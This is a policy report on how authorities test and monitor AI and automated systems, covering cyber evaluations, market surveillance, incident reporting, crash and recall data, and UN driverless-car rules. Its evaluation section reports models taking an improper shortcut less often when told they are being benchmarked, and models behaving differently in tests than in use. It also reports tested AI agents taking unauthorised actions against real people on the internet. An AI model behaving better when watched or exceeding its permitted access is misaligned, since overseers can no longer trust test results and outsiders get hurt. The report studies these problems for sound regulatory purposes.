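An evaluation with few attempts can miss a capability by chance. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reports that in AISI's April tests, Mythos Preview completed the range called The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. If its true success rate was 30 percent, an evaluator who stopped after three attempts would have had a 34 percent chance of seeing only failures, and might have concluded that no model could yet complete the range.

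Test results also depend on how much computing a model can use. The AI Security Institute measured how many of the range's 32 steps each model completed as it processed more tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write. The models kept making progress as the token limit rose to 100 million, the highest tested. A model that failed at 10 million tokens might have got further with 100 million, which a determined attacker could pay for.

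Similarly, GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on Zero Energy shows only that the model did not succeed with the tools, time and instructions AISI gave it. A regulator can learn more from such a failure by asking for the budget, the number of attempts and a graph of the model's progress. If progress stopped long before the budget ran out, the model had probably reached its limit under that procedure. If the model was still progressing at the end, the test was too short to show where that limit was. Testers can also try the procedure on a model known to have the ability, as Kaur recommends.

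### When a model recognises a test

Some models react to signs that they are being tested. This matters little for Zero Energy, where the models succeeded, because recognising a test cannot give a model an ability it lacks. It matters much more when a model behaves well in a safety test and the regulator wants to know whether it will also behave well in ordinary use.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 could complete a task by taking an improper shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the instructions began with a line explaining that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the line barely changed the rate, which went from 57 to 53 percent. A regulator with a limit of 10 percent would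 have passed Fable 5.2 with the extra line and failed it without. The comparison used only one task, and peralice, who did the work in a couple of days, calls it very tentative.

Models can also behave less safely in tests than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar situations during real use. All six did worse in the tests. An authority relying on these tests alone might have judged the models less safe than they were.

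Hsu and Arnesen then changed what the models were told about the tests. Telling them only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Stating the test's true objective, or a false one, changed the results substantially and in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real use was also largest for the models that most often guessed the wrong objective. A model's guess about a test's objective may therefore matter more than whether it recognises the test. This might also explain the result for Fable 5.2, since the added line hinted at what the benchmark measured.

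OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) discusses models' awareness of tests together with external validity, meaning how well a result holds outside the test. OpenAI accepts that each of its methods has limits, so it combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and internal use, simulated deployment, and auditors' searches for failures.

Public evaluators can make tasks more realistic, for example by using the kind of files and messages an office assistant would encounter. They can also run the same task with different descriptions of its purpose. If the results change a lot, a single score is unreliable, although the evaluators still don't know which score is closest to the system's ordinary behaviour.

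To find that out, they need to compare the test with real use. Hsu and Arnesen could do this because OpenAI holds the records of what its models do for customers. AISI would have to ask for such records. The AI Office could demand relevant information, but it would have to protect customers' privacy and check that the provider had not picked the cases that made its model look best.

### When a test causes harm

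Realistic tests can be dangerous. On 28 July 2026, the security team at the AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data transfers leaving the institute's research systems during a routine cyber evaluation. AISI's *Incident Report*, published a week later, explains that the AI agents being tested had open internet access and that some safety filters were off. AISI had run one cyber challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations.

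AISI responded quickly, containing the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the agents had already been acting before then. A short rehearsal might not have revealed the danger. If every run had the same 8 percent chance of going wrong, ten trial runs would have passed without incident more than 40 percent of the time.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the three changes it made before resuming most of its work around the end of September:

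- tighter controls on internet access;
- monitoring of evaluations in real time;
- a review of how it designs evaluations and the environments in which they run.

AISI had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. Testing without access is safer, but the results may understate what a model can do if it would normally download a tool or look up a newly discovered flaw. A replica of the relevant websites would preserve some realism, though someone has to build it and keep it current. With real-time monitoring, testers can allow more access, provided they can stop a run before it causes damage.

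The pause also kept AISI from running its most sensitive cyber tests for about two months, while companies continued to develop new models. A second institute with its own secure facilities could have taken over some of this work.

The EU should learn from the incident before it begins its own evaluations. The evaluation provisions of Regulation 2026/1755 cover access, independence and secrecy. They require outside experts to protect confidential information, but contain no specific rule about preventing a model from attacking third parties during a test. The Commission could add such conditions when it appoints experts. It should also decide in advance who can stop a test and who will notify the people affected.

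### How much should governments test for themselves?

A developer that evaluates its own model knows it best but has a financial interest in the result, as with self-assessment of high-risk systems. The open letter to EU leaders objects that the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. It asks the EU to build the capacity to verify these declarations, including the results of companies' evaluations.

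Besides independence, governments can contribute expertise and testing tools. The AI Security Institute (AISI) argued in 2024 that state evaluators can use national security expertise that others lack. For example, an intelligence agency may know which steps in making a weapon past attackers failed at, and would not want to share that information with a company. AISI's test software, Inspect, is open source, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators already use it. An authority in a smaller country can therefore start with existing tools.

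The main expense is people. At the median cost, 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy would come to about $2,000, far less than the cost of five months of work by security specialists. That work can also become outdated very quickly. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range to "hold for a lot longer". Two models now succeed every time, so the success rate can no longer distinguish them from a more capable successor, although time and cost still can.

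No public authority could repeat every test that a developer runs, but it could repeat a small, unpredictable selection of the tests on which the developer's safety claims most depend, using the same version of the model. It could also keep a few of its own tests secret and focus its specialists on dangers that the state understands better than the company does. A large discrepancy between its results and the developer's would justify a full evaluation.

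Evaluation by public authorities requires skilled testers and a legal right of access. The UK has experienced testers, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that compulsory access would require legislation. The EU has the legal right, but only a small evaluation unit. A sensible reform for the UK would be a narrow right to test the most capable models before release, one that a company could not suspend at another government's request. The EU needs to hire and train evaluators more urgently than it needs further powers.

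## Testing and monitoring systems already in use

Most public evaluations happen around release, when a company can still fix problems cheaply. An authority can also test or monitor a system that people already use.

In active testing, the authority chooses and runs the cases, so it knows how many there were. For example, it might submit 1,000 pairs of CVs to a recruitment program through an ordinary customer account. In passive monitoring, the authority collects records and reports that other people produce, such as a hospital's account of a sepsis alert that failed. Monitoring can cover millions of uses, far more than any test, but the authority learns only what somebody noticed and wrote down.

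### What market surveillance authorities can do

In EU law, market surveillance is the work authorities do to make sure that products on sale meet EU requirements and to protect the public. *Good Practice for Market Surveillance* (2025) takes this definition from Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the general law on such checks. The AI Act extends this law to AI systems.

Under Article 14 of the Regulation, an authority can demand documents, inspect a company without warning and open an investigation without waiting for a complaint. It can also acquire samples under a cover identity and reverse-engineer them. If it finds a breach, it can order a correction, ban sales or have the product recalled. These powers suit a case like PIP's. An inspector could have bought a few breast implants anonymously and analysed the gel instead of relying on PIP's paperwork.

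The AI Act adds powers designed for software. According to the European Commission's *Article 74* page, authorities may inspect and take samples remotely. Providers of high-risk systems must give them full access to the documentation and the training, validation and test data they need for their work. Authorities can see the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other tests have proved insufficient.

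Article 74 does not mention a model's trained parameters, although Annex VII lets notified bodies see them as a last resort. This gap could be a problem because the source code of a system that learns from data may reveal little about its behaviour. An authority might argue that its general powers cover the parameters, but a company could dispute this.

The AI Office has all the Article 14 powers over the systems it supervises, so it too can buy access under a false name. The European Parliament and Council also let it order companies to preserve data and documents, and charge companies that break the rules the full cost of enforcement.

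### Sampling software that changes

A laboratory can't keep a chatbot that runs on the provider's servers and retest it two years later, as it could a toaster, because the provider can replace the model overnight. The results then apply to a version that nobody uses any more, and the authority can't repeat the test if someone challenges them. The authority should therefore record the date, settings, version and complete answers, and ask the provider to keep a copy of the tested version.

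Different customers may also receive different versions at the same time. Suppose a provider gives an update to a random 5 percent of its users. An authority with one account has a 5 percent chance of seeing the update. With 59 accounts, its chance of seeing it at least once is

1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 95 percent.

If a provider introduces an update country by country, 59 test accounts in Dublin may all miss it. A personalised job site may also show a new account very different vacancies from those it shows someone who has used it for three years, so testers of personalised services need accounts with realistic histories.

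Cover identities are harder to maintain when testing business software than when buying consumer products such as toasters. A recruitment company may sell its software only through sales meetings and contracts, and it might become suspicious if a new customer with no staff submitted 1,000 nearly identical CVs in an hour. The authority could spread its tests over several weeks, mix them with ordinary applications, or ask a real customer for help.

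An authority that buys the program learns only how it works with the settings the authority chose. To learn how an employer uses it, the authority would need to obtain the employer's records or send the employer fictitious applications. Article 14 refers to product samples, so whether it permits fictitious applications is less clear.

Reverse engineering is most useful when the model runs on a device the authority can obtain, such as a medical scanner. With a hosted system, the authority has no device to take apart, so it has to rely on outputs or demand access from the provider.

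### Volkswagen's diesel cars

The Volkswagen case is the standard example of a product that passes its test and behaves differently in use. To sell a car in the United States, a manufacturer had to show in a laboratory test that the car met emission limits. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed this test, which ran each car on rollers through a fixed, published sequence of speeds.

In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University used portable equipment to measure the emissions of three diesel cars on public roads in California. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, had commissioned the work, and the researchers published the results in May 2014. The limit for nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, was 0.07 grams per mile.

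| Car | Nitrogen oxides on the road |
|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW X5 | At or below the limit on most routes |

Both Volkswagens met the emissions limit when tested on rollers in the state regulator's laboratory, so the cars were not simply broken. The BMW's results made it unlikely that the equipment or the roads were to blame. But the researchers still didn't know why the Volkswagens emitted so much. Volkswagen told regulators that technical faults and unusual driving conditions were to blame, and in December 2014 it began recalling about 500,000 cars for a software update. California's regulator tested updated cars and found that their emissions were still too high.

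Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that it had cheated on emissions tests, after regulators refused to approve its 2016 models. Its software recognised the laboratory test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and reduced the pollution controls at other times. About 11 million cars worldwide had this software. The published road tests had already shown that emissions were higher on the road than in the laboratory, but the cause was established only 16 months later, when Volkswagen risked losing sales.

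The EU was already preparing an on-road test when the scandal broke. It has applied to new models since September 2017 and to all new cars since September 2019. The test lasts 90 to 120 minutes and covers towns, country roads and motorways. At first a diesel car could emit 168 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre on the road, 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 80, but the EU later reduced this margin. Since September 2020 each member state has also had to check at least one vehicle already on the market for every 40,000 new registrations. The AI Act sets no minimum number of checks for AI systems already on the market.

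An AI supervisor can copy the main comparison in this case by measuring the same product in the official test and in ordinary use. A large discrepancy justifies demanding an explanation but, as the delay in this case shows, does not reveal the cause.

The comparison with AI is weaker on intent. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to cheat, whereas a model may learn to respond to signs of a test without anyone intending it. Finding that a model behaves differently in use than in tests therefore doesn't prove fraud, and investigators may not find any code written to cheat.

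Emissions are also much easier to measure. The law set a limit in grams, every mile of driving produced a reading, and the excess was so large that two cars were enough to reveal it. By contrast, there is no agreed limit on how differently a recruitment program may treat men and women, and a harm that occurs once in 100,000 uses would not show up in a test the size of a few road trips. The researchers could also drive a Volkswagen without the company knowing, while the provider of a hosted AI system receives every query and can change the system's answers.

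### Monitoring by the provider

Authorities can test only a few systems, so most evidence about systems in use will come from providers. *Article 72* of the AI Act (reproduced by Springlex, 2024) requires providers of high-risk systems to carry out post-market monitoring, "actively and systematically" collecting and analysing data on each system's performance throughout its lifetime. Deployers may supply some of these data.

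Waiting for complaints would therefore not be enough. For example, the provider of a sepsis alert could check its scores against patients' later diagnoses each month, separately for each hospital, and count how often doctors ignored the alert. That count might reveal a problem in the ward even if the software's accuracy had not changed.

The provider must include a monitoring plan in the technical documentation, so an authority can compare what the provider promised with what it did. The Act originally required the Commission to adopt a binding template for these plans. The amended version calls for guidance, including a template, by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk rules apply.

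### Reporting serious incidents

If an incident or malfunction leads, directly or indirectly, to serious harm, Article 73 requires the provider to report it to the authority in the country where it happened. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* page gives the deadlines, which run from when the provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of the incident.

| Incident | Latest date for the report |
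|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement of people's rights under EU law | 2 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents, such as serious harm to health or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The provider may send an incomplete report first and finish it later. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures. Medical devices have their own reporting rules, so providers of these devices report only breaches of fundamental rights under Article 73.

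It is often unclear whether an AI system caused an incident. Suppose software that ranks emergency calls gives a low priority to a man with chest pain, and he dies before an ambulance arrives. He might have died anyway, or the dispatcher might have overlooked a warning on the screen. The provider must report most incidents as soon as it establishes a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one, but it must report a death as soon as it suspects a link. The lower threshold is sensible because the provider has a financial interest in doubting that its software was responsible.

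The provider must also investigate, but until it has informed the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause. This matters for software that a company can update in minutes, because an urgent correction may erase the only copy of the fault. The provider can still correct the fault by informing the authorities, saving the old version and then releasing the new one.

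The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gives early detection of risks and quick action as the aims of the duty to report serious incidents. The reports may not achieve either for some time. Digital Policy Alert dates the start of Articles 72 and 73 to 2 August 2026 for AI in regulated products, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply yet, so it is unclear whether any provider has to report. Most systems already on the market when those rules begin will also be exempt from both Articles, so the oldest software may be the least closely monitored.

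### Why incident counts cannot rank systems

Suppose an authority receives the following reports about two chatbots.

| Chatbot | Incidents | Uses | Incidents per million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 10 million | 2 |
| B | 5 | 1 million | 5 |

Chatbot A has four times as many incidents as chatbot B, but B has two and a half times as many per use. The number of uses is the exposure, since each use is a chance for something to go wrong. An authority that knows only the incident counts would investigate the wrong chatbot first.

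Even the rates don't prove that B is less safe. If the two chatbots were equally safe, B would still have at least five of the 25 incidents about 7 percent of the time. People may also use the two chatbots for different things. If they mostly ask A for recipes and B about medicines, B gets much riskier questions and could be safer than A when answering the same ones.

Under-reporting can reverse the ranking. Suppose B's provider learns of every incident, but A's learns of only a quarter. A's true total is 80, or 8 per million uses, which is worse than B's 5. Providers that look hardest for problems will tend to report the most, so an authority that treats a high count as proof of a bad product will give them a reason to stop looking.

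Some failures rarely produce an incident report. A rejected applicant usually can't tell that a program marked her down, because she doesn't see how it scored anyone else. When Epic's original sepsis alert missed two-thirds of the cases in Michigan, each missed case would have looked to staff like an ordinary sick patient. Researchers found the pattern by comparing the scores with medical records. Incident reports are much better at revealing sudden, visible harm than slightly worse outcomes spread over thousands of people.

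Lin and colleagues argue that people often wrongly treat compliance data as an evaluation of which system is better. They say this reasoning can fail because the recorded event may not measure safety, exposure may be unknown, systems may operate in different conditions, and companies may record events differently. They recommend deciding before release which exposure data to keep, because the data may be impossible to reconstruct later. In this position paper, which is based on automated driving, they do not estimate crash rates, and they acknowledge that how well their proposal would work in other fields needs further study.

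### Crash reports in the United States

In 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, ordered named companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles. Under NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, companies must report a crash if the automated system was in use at any time within 30 seconds of it and the crash caused an injury or certain damage. For driver-assistance systems, where a person must keep watching the road, they must report only more serious crashes.

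The order is meant to reveal defects, and even one report can be valuable for that purpose, but the reports are poor material for comparing companies. A company must file a report even if it hasn't verified the information. Some cars send crash data to the manufacturer immediately, while others send so little that the manufacturer may not learn of a crash unless the owner calls. Companies do not have to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel. Espeland (2026), an NHTSA presentation, counts 1,493 crashes between July 2021 and June 2025 in which an automated system had been engaged, and states that it makes no safety claims.

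Reports can also arrive late. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a letter to Tesla, mentions numerous crashes that Tesla reported several months or more after they happened. The deadline had generally been one or five days. According to Claims Journal (2025), Tesla attributed the delays to a data collection problem that it said it had fixed.

NHTSA changed its crash-reporting order in June 2025. Companies must now report the most severe crashes within five days and the others monthly. Consumer Reports (2025) objected that the changes did not meaningfully address under-reporting. Companies can ask NHTSA to withhold from the public the software version, a description of the crash, and whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for. Without the software version, outsiders can't tell whether an update made the cars safer.

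Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, had to filter these reports heavily to make a fair comparison. IIHS (2026) told NHTSA that, after removing duplicates, they excluded 25 percent of the unique records because the incident was not on a public road, a person was driving, or there was no crash. Of the remaining crashes, 78 percent were less severe than those people usually report to the police, and excluding these left about one unique record in six.

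Calculating crash rates also requires the distance driven. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* notes that the robotaxi company Waymo provides its driverless mileage although no rule requires it. Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement* reports that over nearly 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles, 68 percent fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same cities and period.

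This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars had fewer ordinary crashes, but the size of the reduction varied widely between cities. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) gives reductions of 76 percent in Phoenix and 35 percent in San Francisco. In Austin the crash rate was slightly higher than for human drivers, though on a small sample. The crash records end in December 2024, so they do not cover later software. They also provide little evidence about deaths, because American drivers have roughly 1.2 fatalities per 100 million miles and would be expected to have fewer than one in 50 million.

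The study *Rise of the machines* limits its conclusions to the driverless vehicles it examined and warns that classifying written crash descriptions by hand will become unsustainable as fleets grow. IIHS has asked NHTSA to require monthly mileage for each location. This requirement would add little work, since operators can measure mileage automatically, and it would end the dependence on companies willing to share their figures.

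### Recalls of AI medical devices

A recall is stronger evidence of a defect than an unverified report, because a company or regulator has decided that the product needs correcting. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) checked 950 FDA-cleared AI devices against the agency's recall database in November 2024 and found that 60 (6.3 percent) had been recalled at least once.

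Those 60 devices accounted for 182 recalls because Lee and colleagues counted each device affected by each recall notice separately. The most common cause was diagnostic or measurement error, with 109 recalls. About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate reported for all devices cleared by the same route. The 43 percent is a share of recalls, not of AI devices, and the team estimated that 96.6 percent of devices got through their first year without a recall.

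Lee and colleagues also found that devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for manufacturer type, medical specialty and clearance period. This suggests that the missing tests might have caught some of the faults, but companies that skip validation may differ in other ways.

A later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Fraser and Caiani, 2026), is less conclusive. It followed 903 devices up to August 2024, 43 of which were recalled. Devices with missing information about clinical studies had an estimated 39 percent higher risk of recall at any given time than devices with published studies. The plausible range runs from 16 percent lower to about three and a half times as high, so there may be no difference. The US health department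 told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the earlier study's figures.

Recall counts are also hard to interpret without data on use, because a device that nobody uses will seldom be recalled. Publicly traded companies made 53 percent of the devices in Lee and colleagues' study but accounted for 92 percent of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too quickly. Another possibility is that hospitals use these companies' devices more, so faults come to light sooner. The study did not measure how often each device was used.

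The study also left out software updates that manufacturers did not label as recalls. This could matter a great deal for AI, because a dangerous error corrected through a routine update may never appear in the figures. An authority would need to see the update history, including changes made under an approved change control plan, to know how often that happens.

### Learning from harm

The obvious objection to monitoring is that it finds a problem only after someone has been harmed. If a system causes serious harm once in 100,000 uses, and people use it a million times a day, it will harm about 10 people a day. If the provider notices at once but takes the full 15 days to report, and the authority takes another seven to act, the system will have harmed about 220 people. A failure that could kill thousands at once has to be caught before the first incident.

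But more testing before release would probably not have found this fault. Even the largest test set Kaur reviewed, with 2,100 prompts, would have missed it 98 percent of the time. Other failures arise only when people use the system, as when recruiters gradually stop reading low-ranked applications. An authority that refused to consider evidence from systems in use would leave those failures uncorrected.

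A provider can limit the harm a system does before problems are found by releasing it gradually. If only 1 percent of users had received the system at first, about two people would have been harmed in those 22 days instead of 220. But the first case would have taken about 10 days to appear on average, so the provider must wait long enough to detect problems before expanding the release. It also has to choose the first users carefully, because a trial with its most expert customers could miss the mistakes that beginners make.

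Monitoring can also reveal problems before they hurt anyone. If doctors catch a system's wrong recommendation in time, Article 73 does not require a report because no serious harm followed. A provider could still count such near misses under its monitoring plan. Airlines have long collected reports of near misses, often promising not to punish staff who report honestly. Near misses occur more often than disasters, so a change in their rate can show up sooner.

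Monitoring is still not an adequate first defence against a model that might help someone build a weapon, because the person responsible would not report the incident and a recall cannot undo an attack. The authority needs evidence about such a model's capability and safeguards before release. With a recruitment program, an employer can reconsider some decisions, and the main danger is a pattern across many applicants. The authority can reasonably allow release on less evidence if the provider records results from the first day and someone outside the company checks them.

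## Combining tests and deciding what to do next

Monitoring and pre-release tests catch different problems, so a supervisor has to choose a combination of methods. The table gives rough ratings for each method, assuming it is carried out competently, on the five premises that connect a test result to the system's behaviour once deployed.

| Method | Same system | Representative use | Valid measure | Same conduct when observed | No later change |
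|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity assessment | Good, if someone checks the product on sale | Fair | Poor until standards arrive | Poor | Fair, for planned software changes |
| Trial in real use | Good | Good, for similar places | Good, if it counts outcomes | Fair | Poor |
| Regulatory experiment | Good, if the permanent rule is the same | Good, unless firms volunteer | Good, if it counts harm | Poor, since firms know it will end | Poor |
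| Technical audit | Depends on access | Good with real records, fair with invented cases | Depends on the criteria | Fair with hidden accounts, otherwise poor | Poor |
| Public evaluation | Fair, often a pre-release version | Poor | Good for capabilities | Poor, if the model recognises tests | Poor |
| Anonymous purchase and testing | Good | Fair | Fair | Good | Poor, unless repeated |
| Monitoring in use | Good, if logs record the version | Good | Fair, misses what nobody notices | Fair, since providers write most reports | Good |

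The methods also differ in what they demand of an authority and in the decisions they can support.

| Method | Speed | Cost | Access needed | Decision it can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity assessment | Months, sometimes over a year | Low for self-assessment, high for certification | Documents and test data | Correction before release |
| Trial in real use | Six months to several years | High | A willing provider and participants | Guidance, wider release or withdrawal |
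| Regulatory experiment | A year or more | Moderate to high | Legal power to treat firms differently | Guidance and changes to rules |
| Technical audit | Weeks to years | Moderate to very high | Anything from outputs to full access | Further inquiry or correction |
| Public evaluation | Days to months | High, mainly for skilled staff | The model, sometimes without safeguards | Further inquiry, correction or delayed release |
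| Anonymous purchase and testing | Days to weeks | Low | A customer's account | Further inquiry, or correction if others can repeat the result |
| Monitoring in use | Continuous | Low per use | Logs and incident reports | Further inquiry, or withdrawal after serious harm |

Two methods work well together if they depend on different weak assumptions. A notified body can examine a provider's test data but may never see how the product behaves when the provider doesn't know anyone is checking. An inspector with an ordinary customer's account can see that behaviour but may never see the test data. But if an audit and a public evaluation both use the same pre-release version, neither can show whether the provider changed it before launch.

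### The UN rules for automated driving

The UN's new rules for automated driving systems require several of these methods at once. These systems do all the driving while switched on, though some can ask a person to take over. A UN forum of vehicle regulators adopted the rules on 24 June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*.

The UN rules on automated driving systems come in two versions with much the same technical content. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the UN Regulation is for places such as the EU and Japan, where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. It binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise one another's approvals. The Global Technical Regulation (GTR) is a template for a wider group that includes the United States and China. Each country in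 that group decides whether to turn it into national law.

The binding version is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties on 30 July that draft Regulation No. 185 will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. For now, we can judge whether the design of the approvals makes sense, but not how well they work in practice.

Under both versions, a system must be free from unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver". The manufacturer must also define the conditions in which the system may drive, including the roads, speeds and weather. For example, a robotaxi might be allowed to drive in one city at up to 30 miles per hour in any weather except snow. One danger it would face is a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van on a wet night.

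#### The company and its tests

The manufacturer must run a safety management system, a set of procedures for keeping the vehicle safe throughout its development and use. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the system requires periodic internal and external audits. An auditor might ask who decides that the software is ready to drive on wet nights and what happens when a test driver reports a near miss, but the answers don't show whether this taxi can stop in time.

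The manufacturer combines simulation, track tests and road tests. A simulation can run 100,000 versions of the pedestrian scene, with different speeds, clothing and street lighting. The results are useful only if the simulated car behaves like the real one, so the rules require evidence that the simulation is credible. The manufacturer could repeat some of the scenes on a track with a dummy. If the real taxi brakes 0.3 seconds later than the simulated one, it travels about four metres further at 30 miles per hour, and all 100,000 simulated results would understate its stopping distance.

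Track tests use the real car, but only in situations that somebody thought to stage. Road tests can reveal situations nobody expected, such as a pedestrian carrying a large mirror, but these are rare and hard to repeat. A sensible manufacturer adds each unexpected situation to the simulation and tests many variations of it.

#### The safety case

The manufacturer brings the results together in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the pedestrian, part of it might look like this:

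- Claim: the taxi avoids people who step out at night at least as well as a careful driver.
- Evidence: 100,000 simulated scenes, 300 track tests and six months of road tests.
- Argument: the simulated and real cars brake within 0.05 seconds of each other, the scenes reflect the city's streets and accident records, and the company tested the software that it will sell.

The argument distinguishes a safety case from a folder of test reports. An assessor can challenge each step, for example by asking whether the simulated vans are as tall as the city's delivery vans.

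The authority may also run its own confirmatory tests. The website GlobalAutoRegs summarises proposals from April 2026 for official guidance on these tests. One, from the European Commission, would let the assessor choose scenes based on the manufacturer's safety claims and test inside, at the edge of or outside the permitted conditions. For example, an assessor could check how the robotaxi responds to unexpected snow. Another would require a manufacturer to explain the cause of any collision during testing. If the system contributed, the manufacturer would have to show how it had dealt with the fault before getting approval.

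Safety cases can fail badly when nobody challenges them. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the document was full of errors and had missed the dangers that caused the fire. The people preparing it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, so they treated the safety case as mere paperwork.

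#### Reporting after release

After approval, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles, investigate safety problems and report them to the authority. Each vehicle must also record data about the automated system. The manufacturer must report the most serious events promptly and cover broader trends in periodic reports. For the robotaxi, these reports could show that pedestrians in one district step into the road more often than in the simulation.

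The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, objects that "medical attention" is too broad a threshold for reporting an injury in these reports, since it could include someone who gets a bandage at a pharmacy. Consumer Reports (2026), by contrast, wants the reports to include more detail, including the miles driven with the system switched on.

Near misses could provide an earlier warning. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a study of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes that the European Commission presented in October. The distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with an area under the curve of 0.883. This is promising, but the data came from human drivers, so a regulator would have to check whether the measure also predicts crashes by automated cars, which may follow closely and brake faster.

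The EU already had a similar combination for fully automated vehicles. Its 2022 approval rules, on EUR-Lex, cover the manufacturer's safety management, traffic scenarios, the validation of simulations and the reporting of data from vehicles in use.

### Why road tests are not enough

It might seem simpler to drive the cars until they have proved themselves. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation worked out how long this would take in *Driving to Safety* (2016). At the time, Americans had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the calculation behind the rule of three, the number of miles without a death needed to show with 95 percent confidence that a system is at least as safe is

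3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million.

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years.

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed without one | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 2 months |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 1 month |

A system that killed people at half the human rate would probably still fail the test for deaths, because it would have only a 22 percent chance of completing 275 million miles without one. A regulator could instead allow some deaths and compare the system's death rate with the human rate, but Kalra and Paddock estimated that reliably detecting a 20 percent improvement would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years for the same fleet.

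Less serious events are much quicker to count, but a system might avoid small bumps and still make rare, deadly mistakes at high speed. A larger fleet would also save time, since 2,500 cars could drive 275 million miles in six months. But a company with that many cars on the road has already released its product, and it may update the software before the test ends.

Simulation can supply the missing miles cheaply, but it repeats the mistakes built into the simulator. A billion simulated miles without anyone in a wheelchair provide no direct evidence about how the car responds to wheelchair users. The UN rules therefore rely on several imperfect kinds of evidence, each of which can expose errors in the others.

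### How much should depend on pass/fail tests?

The UN rules contain few fixed tests. In March 2026 a co-chair of the group that drafted them said that they rely more on safety management, the safety case and reporting than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria", according to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Sidley adds that the Global Technical Regulation sets no quantitative performance requirements. For instance, the regulation states that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision" but does not specify how a manufacturer should demonstrate this.

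Consumer groups and manufacturers both dislike the vagueness. Consumer Reports argues the comparison with a careful human driver is insufficient without objective criteria. It fears safety cases will become "unreviewed self-attestations" in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation supported adoption of the rules but points out that nobody has defined the careful driver's performance or how much testing is "sufficient". It also thinks the simulation rules are too detailed, since some cover the qualifications of individual staff.

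Vague criteria are a particular problem when countries recognise one another's approvals. Suppose one authority accepts 300 track tests of the pedestrian scene and another would require 3,000. A manufacturer can apply to the more lenient authority and then sell the car in both countries. A British paper from September 2026, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, found a related problem in Regulation No. 185, where some requirements have no provisions for assessing them and some assessment provisions match no requirement.

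The best argument against fixed tests is that they cover only a few situations, and a manufacturer can design its car to pass them. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed a fixed, published test for years. A test that is useful for a lorry that drives only on motorways would also be of little use for a robotaxi in a city centre. Sidley notes that flexible rules can work in countries with very different systems of vehicle approval.

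This reply justifies varied tests, but not an undefined pass mark. A regulator could let the manufacturer choose its methods and still require it to state in advance what result would count as a failure. The robotaxi company might commit to its cars stopping in time in 99.9 percent of the scenes in which a careful driver could have stopped. The assessor would then test this on scenes the company had not seen. France's position paper, published by the research institute IRT SystemX (2020), similarly recommended combining standardised tests with specific ones based on how and where each system will drive.

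### Triage when there are too many systems

A vehicle authority can examine each type of automated car in depth, but an authority responsible for recruitment software may have a thousand systems to supervise. It needs triage, a quick way to decide which systems to examine more closely.

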